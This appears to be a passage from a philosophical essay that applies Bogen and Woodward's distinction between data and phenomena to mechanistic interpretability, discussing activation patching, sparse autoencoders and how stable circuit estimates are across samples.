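Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A check might be independent of the theory being tested but still depend on another theory that scientists later give up. The argument from the positions of the bursts, for instance, assumes that liquid stops neutrons quickly. Premise 4 is therefore a historical claim and needs historical evidence. Bogen and Woodward cite the neutral current experiments. They think it unlikely that later physicists will find the design of these experiments badly mistaken, and they expect that any future theory of the weak force will have to account for neutral currents. These predictions are reasonable, but they concern a single case and were made fifteen years after the discovery.

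### Four places where theory can enter

Philosophers have variously used "theory-laden" to mean that theory can affect what scientists perceive, the words they use, how they produce their data, or what they infer from the data.

Hanson was mainly concerned with perception. Kuhn discussed an experiment in which people looked at a black four of hearts and saw an ordinary red one. Similarly, French physicists in the early twentieth century reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, that does not exist. The recent discovery of X-rays had made another discovery seem likely, and national pride also encouraged them. Errors like these are serious, but scientists can look for them as the Cambridge group did.

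Theory can also affect what words mean. Someone who thinks heat is a fluid, as many scientists once did, means something different by "temperature" than a modern physicist does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers came to concentrate on observation reports because they thought of a theory as a system of sentences, to be compared with other sentences. In *Observations, Theories and the Evolution of the Human Spirit* (1992), Bogen and Woodward object to treating all evidence as if it had the structure of a sentence. A photograph does not have that structure, and two people who disagree about what heat is can still mark the same height on a thermometer.

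Producing data depends more heavily on theory, because scientists decide what to build and what to record. Galison (1983), in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended*, recounts that both groups had designed their equipment for other purposes, such as looking for a particle that was supposed to carry the weak force. Physicists made little effort to test theories like Weinberg and Salam's until Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman proved that the infinite quantities in these theories' calculations could be removed. The two groups turned to neutral currents only after that proof. Theory determined when they looked, but the equipment they already had could detect neutral currents.

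A choice of this kind can still leave gaps in the evidence. Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, discusses the "zebra pattern", stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in the rock of the ocean floor, as a case where scientists ignored data that seemed irrelevant from their theoretical point of view. So a body of evidence could be stable and contain only true findings while leaving out those that would have counted against the accepted theory.

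Finally, inferring a phenomenon from data involves theory. Averaging thermometer readings requires assumptions about their errors, and the CERN physicists relied on assumptions about how neutrons travel.

Most of this dependence is harmless, because the assumptions do not include the theory under test. Physicists who accepted the Weinberg–Salam theory and those who favored its rivals agreed that charged particles leave trails of bubbles, so both groups could use the photographs. The dependence is circular when scientists can trust the evidence for a theory only by assuming that theory. For example, a mercury thermometer works because mercury, a metal, expands when heated, so someone who uses one to test whether metals expand when heated is assuming an instance of the claim. They can avoid this circularity by checking the thermometer against one that works differently, such as one that measures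 the pressure of a gas at a fixed volume.

A test that relies on the theory it is testing can still be informative, because the result may go against the theory. It is worthless if its result would have favoured the theory whatever the world was like. This is the worry about using sparse autoencoders to show that features are directions, since an autoencoder produces directions whether or not features are directions. Schindler adds that dependence on theory is also harmful when supporters of rival theories make incompatible assumptions and so cannot agree on what they have observed, and when it leads scientists to notice only the evidence that confirms their theory.

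### McAllister on endless patterns

Even if scientists can detect errors, they may still have a choice about what counts as a phenomenon. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, starts from the fact that anyone can describe a series of readings as a regular pattern plus a remainder:

reading = pattern + remainder

Every set of data contains infinitely many patterns, because for any pattern one picks, there is some remainder that can be added to it to give the data. Describing the eight earlier readings of lead's melting point as a constant 327.5 degrees leaves remainders whose squares add up to 0.56. Describing them as a melting point that alternates between 327.3 and 327.7 degrees leaves remainders of 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, whose squares add up to only 0.16. The alternating pattern fits better, though hardly anyone would believe that lead behaves like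 this.

Bogen and Woodward could say that only patterns with small enough remainders correspond to phenomena. McAllister replies that investigators would then have to choose how small. If no remainder were allowed, the only pattern left would be the list of readings, which is the data again. Requiring the pattern to be simple raises the same problem, because investigators would have to choose how simple. McAllister concludes that a phenomenon is whatever pattern an investigator decides to treat as one. Kepler treated planetary orbits as ellipses, while Newton treated them as curves that depart slightly from ellipses because other bodies pull on the planets. In McAllister's view, neither identified the one true phenomenon.

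An experimenter who took the alternating pattern seriously would take eight more readings. If those alternated too, the experimenter would look for a cause, such as two people taking turns reading the thermometer. Otherwise, the experimenter would drop the idea.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects this test. A pattern that fits the new readings badly is still present in them with a larger remainder, so a bad fit is evidence about the size of the remainder, not about whether the pattern is real. This is correct for patterns as McAllister defines them, but, as Apel argued in the case of the planet, a phenomenon is not a pattern in the data. The experimenter was considering a claim about lead, that its melting point alternates, and the new readings are evidence against that claim.

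McAllister now goes further than in 1997 and holds that all patterns are evidence of structures in the world, because every part of the data must have a cause in the world. He gives the example of astronomers who recorded the light of stars and treated the dark lines left by atmospheric ozone as noise. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how the amount of ozone changed during the twentieth century.

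The example is a good one, but it does not show that all patterns have equal standing. *Degrees of value ladenness and signal to noise ratio* (2025) follows Woodward in defining signal as the features of the data that the phenomenon caused, and noise as the features that other factors caused. By this definition, whether the ozone lines are noise depends on what the investigator wants to know. McAllister is right that investigators choose their questions, but they do not choose the answers, such as whether ozone caused the lines. The alternating readings may have come from a mixture of impurities, draughts and lapses of attention on one afternoon. McAllister can call that mixture a structure, but it will probably never occur again, and Bogen and Woodward expect phenomena to recur.

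### Schindler on theories as guides to reliability

Schindler's objection threatens premise 3 more directly. He argues that scientists often use a theory to decide which data to trust, even when they are testing that same theory with those data.

Franklin had already allowed theory a role in showing that results are reliable. In 1983, physicists discovered the W bosons, charged particles that carry the weak force. Two experiments put their mass at 81 and 80 GeV/c² (a unit of particle mass), with errors of several units, and theory had predicted 82. Franklin thinks this agreement helped to show that the experiments were sound. Schindler adds that scientists also use theories to reject results. When a group of physicists reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, most of their colleagues immediately suspected a mistake, because Einstein's theory of relativity had succeeded so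 often. Physics World's *Avoiding artefacts* alludes to the sort of fault involved, a loose connection between a GPS receiver and a clock.

That suspicion was not circular. Relativity gave physicists a reason to look for a fault, but whether a connection was loose did not depend on the theory, and a physicist who rejected relativity could also have checked the equipment.

The risk is that scientists will look harder for faults in unwelcome results than in welcome ones. Schindler rightly replies that scientists always risk ending their search too early, but here the errors would all favour the same side. Suppose ten experiments support a theory, ten contradict it, and three in each group have a hidden fault. If scientists examine only the ten that contradict the theory, they will discard three and be left with ten results for the theory and seven against, although the sound results are evenly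 divided. They can avoid this by checking every experiment equally thoroughly, ideally before they know its result.

Schindler also describes cases in which scientists search for a fault, find none, and reject the data anyway. If the evidence for and against the theory is roughly equal, and scientists reject the evidence against it only because it conflicts with the theory, their reasoning is circular. Schindler thinks rejecting the data can still be rational if the theory has strong support from elsewhere, and he counts the support as strong when the theory is consistent, simple and unifying. One of his examples is the 1919 confirmation of Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight.

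This contradicts Bogen and Woodward, who do not think that a theory's explanatory virtues make data reliable. In such a case, premise 3 means only that the scientists *can* check reliability without the theory, not that they did. That may still be true if a later experiment with better equipment settles the matter. Until then, the disputed result does not belong in a stable evidential base.

Schindler (2008), in *How to Discern a Physical Effect from Background Noise*, also challenges Bogen and Woodward's best case, neutral currents. He argues that statistics and other methods that start from the data were not enough to separate neutral currents from the background. In his view, physicists accepted the currents as genuine only because the Weinberg–Salam theory gave them an additional reason to.

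There is some evidence on the other side. David Cline, a leading member of the American group, had been committed for most of his career to the view that neutral currents do not exist. In December 1973 he wrote to his colleagues that he did not see how to make the effect go away. Attachment to the new theory does not explain his change of mind well, though he could still have given the theory some weight. Bogen and Woodward themselves say that the estimates of the neutron background left some physicists unconvinced. So the theory may well have helped the dispute end when it did. Even then, the case for neutral currents need not still depend on the theory, because a community can accept a finding partly for theoretical reasons and later acquire enough independent evidence to do without them.

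### Massimi's Kantian view and Woodward's defence

The philosopher Michela Massimi defends a view inspired by Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind contributes to the order people find in experience. A passage by Massimi, which the blog post *50 words for snow* discusses, suggests that Bogen and Woodward oversimplify when they write as if phenomena were there in nature for scientists to detect. To identify a phenomenon, scientists need a theory that describes the causes at work. For example, a burst with no muon track looks the same whether a neutrino or a neutron caused it, and someone without the concept of a neutrino could not ask which it was.

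The post grants that people need some understanding of causes before they can identify a phenomenon, but questions whether it has to come from a scientific theory. The Cambridge group, for example, needed to know only that a shield blocks particles. Often it does come from a theory, as with neutrinos, and then it matters which one. Physicists who thought that neutral currents did not exist also had the concept of a neutrino and knew what a neutral current would look like. The description Massimi asks for came from physics that both sides accepted.

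Woodward takes a similar line in his 2011 defence of the distinction. He accepts that a conclusion about a phenomenon goes beyond the data, so the inference always needs further assumptions about the world, and these can be mistaken. But he claims that they usually do not have to include the theory that explains the phenomenon. An experimenter who measures the melting point of lead needs assumptions about thermometers and errors, but does not need to know why lead melts at that temperature.

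This answers Massimi only where scientists can describe the phenomenon without using the theory under test. They can easily do so for lead, which people were melting long before anyone had a theory of its structure. Describing the phenomenon independently is harder in a young science where the theory under test is the only source of the concept.

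## Which interpretability evidence is data and which is phenomenon

Mechanistic interpretability is a young science of this kind. Researchers often know of a supposed feature only through a tool that assumes there are features to find, and they disagree about how to divide a network into parts. Bogen and Woodward did not discuss neural networks in 1988, so using their distinction here means applying its criteria to new cases. Data depend on the peculiarities of one experiment. Phenomena recur in different settings, and scientists can usually detect them in more than one way. These criteria suggest the following classification, which is least certain in the middle rows:

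| Item | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Activation record | The 101,376 numbers saved for the sentence about Anna's keys | Data |
| One patching run | The logit difference falls from 3 to 1 when a researcher replaces one head's output | Data |
| Average over many runs | The mean drop for that head over 100 similar sentences | Data model |
| Sparse autoencoder output on one input | The few learned directions that are active at the word "keys" | Data model |
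| Feature | A direction that stands for something and that the network uses | Candidate phenomenon |
| Circuit | A group of heads that identifies the indirect object | Candidate phenomenon, or an explanation of one |
| General theory | Superposition | Theory |

The activation record is clearly data. Its numbers depend on the names, the verb and even the comma, so a sentence about Maria lending Paul a book would produce different numbers even if the network handled both sentences in the same way. Bogen and Woodward also thought that data, like the bubble chamber photographs, typically occur only in special experimental settings. That description fits activations less well, because the network computes them whenever anyone gives it the sentence, and only the saved record depends on a researcher.

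In a patching run, the researcher also chooses the altered sentence, the component and the measure, so the drop from 3 to 1 is data too.

Superposition is a theory because it is general and would explain facts such as why a neuron responds to both cats and cars. That neuron's behaviour is a phenomenon because it recurs with many different pictures, and a researcher can confirm it without believing in superposition.

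### Data models

A data model is a processed version of the records, which scientists have checked and put into a form that they can compare with a theory. The idea comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, describes an experiment on learning in which a person sits in front of a panel and presses one of two keys on each trial. A light then comes on above one of the keys to reinforce that response. According to the theory under test, reinforcing a key changes the probability *p* of pressing it on the next trial to

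*p*′ = (1 − θ)*p* + θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the speed of learning. If *p* is 0.5 and θ is 0.1, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

This theory describes infinite sequences of trials, whereas an experimenter might test 40 people for 600 trials each. It also contains θ, which nobody can observe. Nobody can therefore compare the theory directly with the experiment, so Suppes places several levels between them. The data model is a list of 40 sequences that record only which key each person pressed and which light came on. It also has to pass statistical tests, for example that the lights followed the planned probabilities for every person and throughout the experiment. The experimenter deals with loud noises, bad smells and the time of day through general precautions, because nothing in the theory corresponds to them.

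An average over many patching runs is a data model in roughly this sense. The researcher keeps the importance scores, leaves out most other facts about the runs, and may discard sentences the network got wrong before patching. The researcher needs a reason for discarding runs other than an unwelcome result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. After calculating a value that disagreed with his others, he wrote "Won't work", and he never published the result or his reason for omitting it. A researcher who discards sentences the network got wrong has a better reason, because there was no correct answer for the patch to disrupt. But the average then applies only to sentences the network gets right.

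A head's mean score can also differ from its score on every sentence. For example, a head that scores 4 on half of the sentences and 0 on the other half has a mean score of 2. If a head has a similar effect on new sentences and under other ways of altering them, it is reasonable to treat the effect as a phenomenon, though it may hold only for a narrow class of sentences.

Feest (2017) defends this use of the word in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*. People can remember more items by chunking them, or grouping them into larger units. Bogen and Woodward count chunking as a phenomenon, but it is also an effect that psychologists produce in experiments. Feest concludes that stable experimental effects are phenomena and that phenomena range from very local to very general. On this view, the average score is a data model, and the stable effect it measures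 is a local phenomenon.

The output of a sparse autoencoder is harder to classify because it looks like an observation. When a researcher gives the network a sentence, the autoencoder converts the network's activations into other quantities, which it returns as a short list of active "features". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's account of such conversions. Geologists, for example, send sound into the ground, time its echoes, and convert the times into depths. The conversion needs a model of the rock, because sound travels at different speeds in different materials. If the model is wrong, the depths will be wrong even if the times are right.

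The output of a sparse autoencoder likewise depends on its assumptions about features, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that particular designs add further assumptions. For example, some designs discard small values, which makes sense only if a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. The list of active features is therefore evidence about features rather than an observation of them, and it can be misleading even when the activations are exact.

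### Records that researchers can derive

Bogen and Woodward's first premise is that theories explain phenomena, not data, partly because data are too complicated to explain systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerve fibres. No theory of nerves could predict Katz's readings, because they depended on the positions of the electrodes, the slow deterioration of the nerve and vibrations in the building, including those from Katz's teacher A. V. Hill walking heavily on the stairs.

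In a neural network, by contrast, anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate every number in an activation record, apart from small rounding differences. For example, if a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 4, has the weights 2 and −1, and adds a constant of 0.5, its activation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Calculating a language model's activations involves repeating such steps, along with a few other operations.

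This derivation meets the first of Bogen and Woodward's two demands on explanation, since it traces in detail how each activation depends on the weights and the input. It less obviously meets the second, which is to unify different facts under a few principles. It does unify a great deal in one respect, because a single set of weights determines the network's activations for every possible text. But GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, and they are specific to that network. Another network that learned the same task from a different random starting point would need a different derivation. Even within one network, someone could work through every multiplication for two sentences without seeing that the network used the same method for both.

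Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which means finding a short description from which one can recover the observations, but they add that compression is not enough. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but reading the zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the document better. If compression were enough, the weights might seem an excellent explanation, since a finite list of numbers generates activations for an unlimited number of texts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider researchers' knowledge of networks essentially complete at the level of arithmetic but still poor at the level of methods or algorithms.

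The premise therefore needs a different defence for neural networks. Bogen and Woodward thought that explaining data would often be impossible and would have little scientific point even where it was possible. Only the second claim can support the premise here. It is plausible for a general theory like superposition, which does not predict any particular activation. Deriving the 768 numbers in the stream at the word "keys" would add little to that theory.

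Exact derivation also changes what scatter in the results means. Repeated readings of lead's melting point differ because of errors, but repeating a patching run with the same settings gives the same score. Scores vary when the researcher changes the sentence. Suppose one head scores 2.0, 1.2, 2.9, 0.4, 2.5, 1.8, 3.1 and 2.1 on eight sentences. The mean is 2.0, and the standard error, calculated as for lead, is about 0.3. A reading for lead well below the others is probably a mistake, but the score of 0.4 correctly shows that the head mattered little for that sentence.

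The mean of 2.0 therefore estimates the average score over a population of sentences, which the researcher has to choose, rather than a single true score obscured by errors. If all eight sentences have two people arriving and one handing something to the other, the standard error doesn't apply to sentences with a different structure. Glymour's distinction between a sample and a population fits this case better than it fits the melting point of lead. Even the population average doesn't settle what the head does, since two heads with quite different functions could have the same average score.

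### Circuits as explanations

In the philosophy of biology, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities produce a phenomenon, as when the parts of a kidney work together to filter blood. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts and working out how they interact to produce "a phenomenon of interest". Williams and colleagues write that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a phenomenon, which for a neural network may be a piece of behaviour.

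Kästner and Crook describe an example from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They later found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to images and to text. The phenomenon here is the mistake, and the neurons are part of its explanation.

This creates a problem for calling a circuit a phenomenon. The network's ability to complete sentences like the one about Anna's keys is an excellent example of a phenomenon, because people can test it on many sentences without a theory of features. If the circuit is only a proposed explanation of this ability, Bogen and Woodward's argument gives researchers reason to expect that the ability will remain an accepted finding, but no reason to expect the same of the circuit. The stable evidence in interpretability would then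 consist mostly of facts anyone could learn without looking inside the network.

The network's behaviour can be a phenomenon even though it is easy to observe. Bogen and Woodward originally emphasized that most phenomena are unobservable, but Norelli and colleagues note that Woodward decided in 2011 that the distinction between data and phenomena does not depend on observability.

But the same item can explain one thing and need explaining itself. Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A nerve cell's firing helps explain what a brain does, and the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane explains the firing. Apel's planet, which explains its star's changing velocity, has a similar double role.

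The same finding can be a phenomenon in one inquiry and part of an explanation in another. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, are neurons that respond to curves. Kästner and Crook recount that the circuit behind these neurons spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and that it builds lines out of simpler patterns and then curves out of lines. The circuit explains why the neurons respond to curves, and that response can in turn help to explain how the network recognizes objects.

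Researchers can use a circuit as independent evidence for a theory of how networks behave only if they have reasons to think it exists besides the fact that it would explain the network's behaviour. Researchers studying InceptionV1 considered whether their neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects, not to curves in general. They tested this by showing the network artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the curves' colour and whether or not the shapes were filled in. This result directly supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general, whether or not that claim helps to explain how the network classifies pictures.

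Feest offers a useful alternative to calling the whole circuit a phenomenon. She restricts "phenomenon" to regularities such as chunking, in which people group items together in memory. She calls working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a short time, an "object of research", which may consist of several phenomena whose relations are unclear. She uses a dispute about its capacity to show that scientists often don't yet know exactly what they are studying. George Miller put the capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later argued for four, plus or minus one, because people may have grouped some of the items into chunks, but other psychologists disputed his way of identifying chunks.

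Circuits fit this description well. A researcher may have good evidence that three heads each affect the network's choice of name, without knowing whether a fourth belongs with them or whether the same group also handles questions. Each head's stable effect is a phenomenon, while the circuit is an object of research that the effects help to describe. A later researcher could change which heads count as part of the circuit and still accept the effects. But evidence for the separate effects alone does not show that the heads work together.

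### Effects that need an intervention

In the patching run on the sentence about Anna's keys, one head at the last word has the output it would have if Anna were handing over the keys, while the rest of the network has processed a sentence in which Tom hands them over. Perhaps no ordinary sentence would produce this combination, in which case the drop in the logit difference might occur only when a researcher intervenes.

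Hacking could still have called the patching effect a phenomenon, because he thought physicists make most phenomena in the laboratory. Bogen and Woodward's main example counts against that view, since neutral currents also occur in many kinds of radioactive decay. The patching effect seems closer to Hacking's description.

But the researcher wants to learn about the network when nobody is interfering with it. The network's answer may depend on a head even if nobody ever replaces the head's output, just as a piece of lead has a melting point of about 327°C even if nobody ever heats it that much. Norelli and colleagues note that Woodward holds that causal relationships have to be understood counterfactually, in terms of what would happen if something were different. The network's dependence on the head is the candidate phenomenon, and the drop in a patched run is evidence for it.

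The weakness of this answer is that a patch may put the network into a state in which it works unusually, whereas heating lead to its melting point does not create a different metal. Replacing a head's output with random noise makes this more likely, because the later layers may receive values unlike any they received in training. Researchers can partly check for this problem by using several kinds of intervention, such as swapping in outputs from different sentences or replacing the head's output with its average. They can also test whether the network makes more errors on ordinary sentences to which the head happens to respond weakly. Such errors would be evidence that the network also depends on the head when nobody intervenes, but they could have other causes, since a sentence that weakens one head's response may affect many other heads.

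### Prediction without phenomena

Norelli and colleagues accept that data differ from phenomena but deny that science must always go through phenomena. They describe a machine-learning model that learned to recognize lung cancer from scans labelled malignant or benign. Researchers used it to make predictions about new scans and could check them against further data. In another case, researchers used a causal model built from genetic data to divide breast cancers into five subgroups with different mechanisms. Norelli and colleagues count such models as low-level theories because the models represent, generalize and in some cases explain.

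The lung cancer case supports their view less than it may seem to. The model could still tell malignant from benign growths when researchers compared growths of the same size, which suggested that size matters less for diagnosis than doctors had thought. That finding is about lung cancer, not just one set of scans. If it is true, it should hold in other hospitals, and pathologists should be able to confirm it by other means, so it looks very much like a phenomenon. Norelli and colleagues themselves say that such models can help scientists find new phenomena, but they also admit that this model is a black box and explains only in a minimal sense.

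Their argument is stronger when applied to interpretability. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations and then test how accurately it reconstructs new ones. They can do this without first establishing any phenomenon, and the autoencoder may predict the data very well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and make agreement with activations part of the definition of a faithful explanation. An explanation has to go through the same steps as the network, so the values it gives for each layer should closely match the network's own. By this standard, an explanation of a particular network is judged partly by how well it fits the data.

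How closely an explanation has to match the activations depends on what researchers want to use it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that nobody can interpret a network as such, only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation that matched every activation exactly would have to include details that matter for only one sentence. Some mismatch is therefore acceptable, and researchers need to decide which parts of the record the explanation should account for. Bogen and Woodward wanted the concept of phenomena to solve much the same problem.

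Accurate prediction also doesn't show why the prediction was accurate. Suppose a hospital scans its most serious cases on a machine that leaves a faint mark in the corner of each image. A model could use the mark to predict cancer in that hospital's scans without learning anything about cancer. Similarly, an autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activations using directions that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

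The first premise therefore has to be narrower for interpretability than for physics. Researchers still test general theories such as superposition mainly against phenomena, but they can test a detailed model of one network directly against that network's activations. If they later gave up the idea that features are directions, they could still use the activations to test its replacement, provided that they kept the network.

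### What one patching run can establish

The CERN physicists could not tell whether any particular photograph showed a neutral current or a stray neutron. A researcher who patches a network is in a much better position, because the patched run differs from the clean run only in the replaced output and its consequences, and both runs give the same results when repeated. If the software works properly, one run is enough to establish that replacing a particular head's output lowered the logit difference by two for a particular sentence. Repeating the run is useful only for finding programming errors.

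This is a singular causal claim, the kind Bogen and Woodward allow about individual data. It does not follow that the head would matter if Maria were lending a book to Paul.

The run also cannot establish what information the head carries. In the clean sentence, "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the repeated name is Tom, which was introduced second. In the altered sentence, it is Anna, which was introduced first. The head might therefore carry the identity of the repeated name or its place in the order, and either would produce a drop.

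A different patch could separate these possibilities. The researcher could take the head's output from "When Tom and Anna arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the repeated name is still Tom but comes first, and put it into the clean run. If the head carries only the name's identity, the patch should change little. If the head carries only the name's place, the patch should make the network treat Anna, the first name in the clean sentence, as the repeated one, and the score for "Anna" should fall.

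A single run can settle some general claims. One run in which the patch changes the answer refutes the claim that the head never matters, just as one mislabelled apple shows that a written word can mislead CLIP. One correct answer after a head is removed refutes the claim that the network always needs that head. But researchers usually want to know how a network handles a whole class of sentences, which requires many runs on sentences that represent the class, not just the wording they tried first.

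## Circuits as phenomena estimated from many runs

To find a circuit, researchers combine the scores from many patching runs and then decide which parts of the network to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each score as a measurement and the circuit as an estimate that might have come out differently with other data. If the circuit for a task is a phenomenon, estimates of it should agree fairly well when researchers change the data or the method.

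### From scores to a circuit

Méloux and colleagues score edges instead of whole components. An edge carries one component's output to the input of a later one, so patching it changes what that later component receives. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

For an edge *e*, a clean input *x* and an altered input *x*<sub>corr</sub>, the importance score is

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*<sub>corr</sub>) = *Y*(*x*, *M*<sub>*e*</sub>(*x*<sub>corr</sub>)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*<sub>*e*</sub>(*x*))

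Here *Y* is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and *M*<sub>*e*</sub> is the value passed along the edge for a given input. The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the clean run. For the sentence about Anna's keys, the score is 1 − 3 = −2. The minus sign means the patch lowered the right answer's score.

Researchers want to know how much the edge matters across a whole population of input pairs, *D*. That quantity is the population mean:

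μ<sub>*e*</sub> = average of *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*<sub>corr</sub>) over all pairs in *D*

Nobody can run every pair, so researchers estimate the mean from a sample of *n* pairs:

*Ŝ*(*e*) = (1/*n*) × [*S*(*e*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>corr,1</sub>) + … + *S*(*e*, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, *x*<sub>corr,*n*</sub>)]

Finally, a selection rule *A* with settings Λ turns the estimates for all the edges into a circuit:

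*C* = *A*(all the *Ŝ*(*e*), Λ)

A simple rule would keep the 20 edges whose scores are furthest from zero and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

Most of this resembles measuring the melting point of lead. One score corresponds to one thermometer reading, the sample estimate to the mean of the readings, and the population mean to the melting point. But the selection rule has no counterpart in that experiment. It uses thousands of estimates to decide which edges belong to the circuit, so a small error in one estimate can add or remove an edge.

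Exact scores also require a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge and input, or about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small with 100 inputs, so researchers usually approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to a very small change in that value. This works well only if the rate stays about the same over the whole change. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the altered input and the clean one.

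### How much the estimates vary

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, the network identifies the indirect object, as in the sentence about Anna. In the second, it chooses a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In the third, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should prefer endings above 45. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model, including one trained further to follow instructions.

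Exact scores were computed only for GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object and year tasks. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The spread in the exact scores comes from differences between sentences. Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's importance is not a fixed property of the edge. That is right for importance on a single input, but the population mean can still be stable. A modest number of inputs is enough to estimate that mean despite the spread. The standard error falls to a tenth of the mean with 25 independent inputs if the standard deviation is half the mean, and with 100 if it equals the mean.

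The circuits were less stable than these figures might suggest. To see how much a circuit depends on the sample, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew inputs at random from their data set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some inputs appeared several times and others not at all. They searched for a circuit using each of 100 such samples, then repeated the search with newly generated data sets and with paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

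They did not paraphrase the verb task, so the averages they report do not cover the same tasks. The last column leaves that task out of all three averages, using their figures for each model:

| Change in the data | Mean Jaccard index as reported | Without the verb task |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New data sets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

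If two circuits have the same number of edges, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72 percent of their edges, and an index of 0.43 means about 60 percent. The verb task raises the bootstrap average partly because GPT-2 small has an index of 1.00 on it. With most settings, GPT-2 small's circuit for that task had only one edge.

The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new data sets did, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new data sets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but more robust to changes in the kind of prompt, yet new data sets contain sampling noise too. The experiments probably differed in some other way, because the circuits also differed greatly in quality. On the indirect-object task, circuits for the basic Llama model disagreed with the full network on 66 percent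 of inputs under the bootstrap, but only 15 percent with new data sets.

A circuit that usually gives a different answer from the network is a poor estimate of how the network does the task, so its instability is weak evidence about whether better circuits are unstable. The year task provides better evidence, because the Llama circuits disagreed with the network on only about 21 percent of inputs and their bootstrap indices were still just 0.42 and 0.33. The indirect-object circuits for GPT-2 small disagreed with the network less often, on 11 percent of inputs, and had a higher index of 0.67.

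Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of nine edges that share eight have an index of exactly 0.8. The paper gives bootstrap figures for eight combinations of model and task, and only the verb task on GPT-2 small meets the proposed threshold.

They also acknowledge several limits. They studied only circuits found with EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly clear rules. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the most important edges were always the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) hints at this, though it compared only two random draws of examples, which are too few to settle the matter. It found circuits from each draw and averaged the directions that each circuit used. The edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but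 the averaged directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means identical.

### How good measurements give unstable circuits

Suppose edge A has a population mean of 0.50 and edge B a mean of 0.48, ignoring signs. Both have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the researcher measures each on 100 independent inputs. The circuit has room for only one edge.

1. The standard error of each estimate is 0.25 / √100 = 0.025, or about 5 percent of the mean.
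2. The standard error of the difference between the estimates is √(0.025² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.035.
3. The true difference is 0.02, which is only 0.57 of that standard error. With normally distributed errors, the sample will put B ahead of A about 29 percent of the time.

Even after measuring both edges well, the researcher will often choose the wrong one. In a real search, researchers usually measure all edges on the same inputs, so reversals will be rarer if the two scores tend to rise and fall together and more common if they tend to move in opposite directions.

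A few such reversals make a large difference to the Jaccard index. If two circuits of 20 edges share 15, there are 25 distinct edges between them, and the index is 15/25, or 0.6. The list of edges can therefore be unstable even when the means are stable, and it may make the evidence look worse than it is. A researcher could avoid some of this by reporting each edge's estimate and standard error instead of only whether the circuit includes it.

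More data also helps. With 1,000 inputs per edge, the sample would reverse A and B about 4 percent of the time, and with 10,000 it would almost never do so.

Better scores also help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a fault in EAP-IG, which scores an edge by multiplying its total change by the average gradient. Suppose the input moves from altered to clean in three equal steps, during which the edge's value rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The edge contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG gives it 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 because the total change includes the middle step, which had no effect on the output. Another edge that contributes exactly 1, at a constant rate, correctly scores 1 but ranks below the first edge when it should rank above it.

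Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient in each step by the edge's change in that step. They tested it on four models and the same three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, overlapping as much or more across the sets, but they did not consistently reproduce the network's behaviour better.

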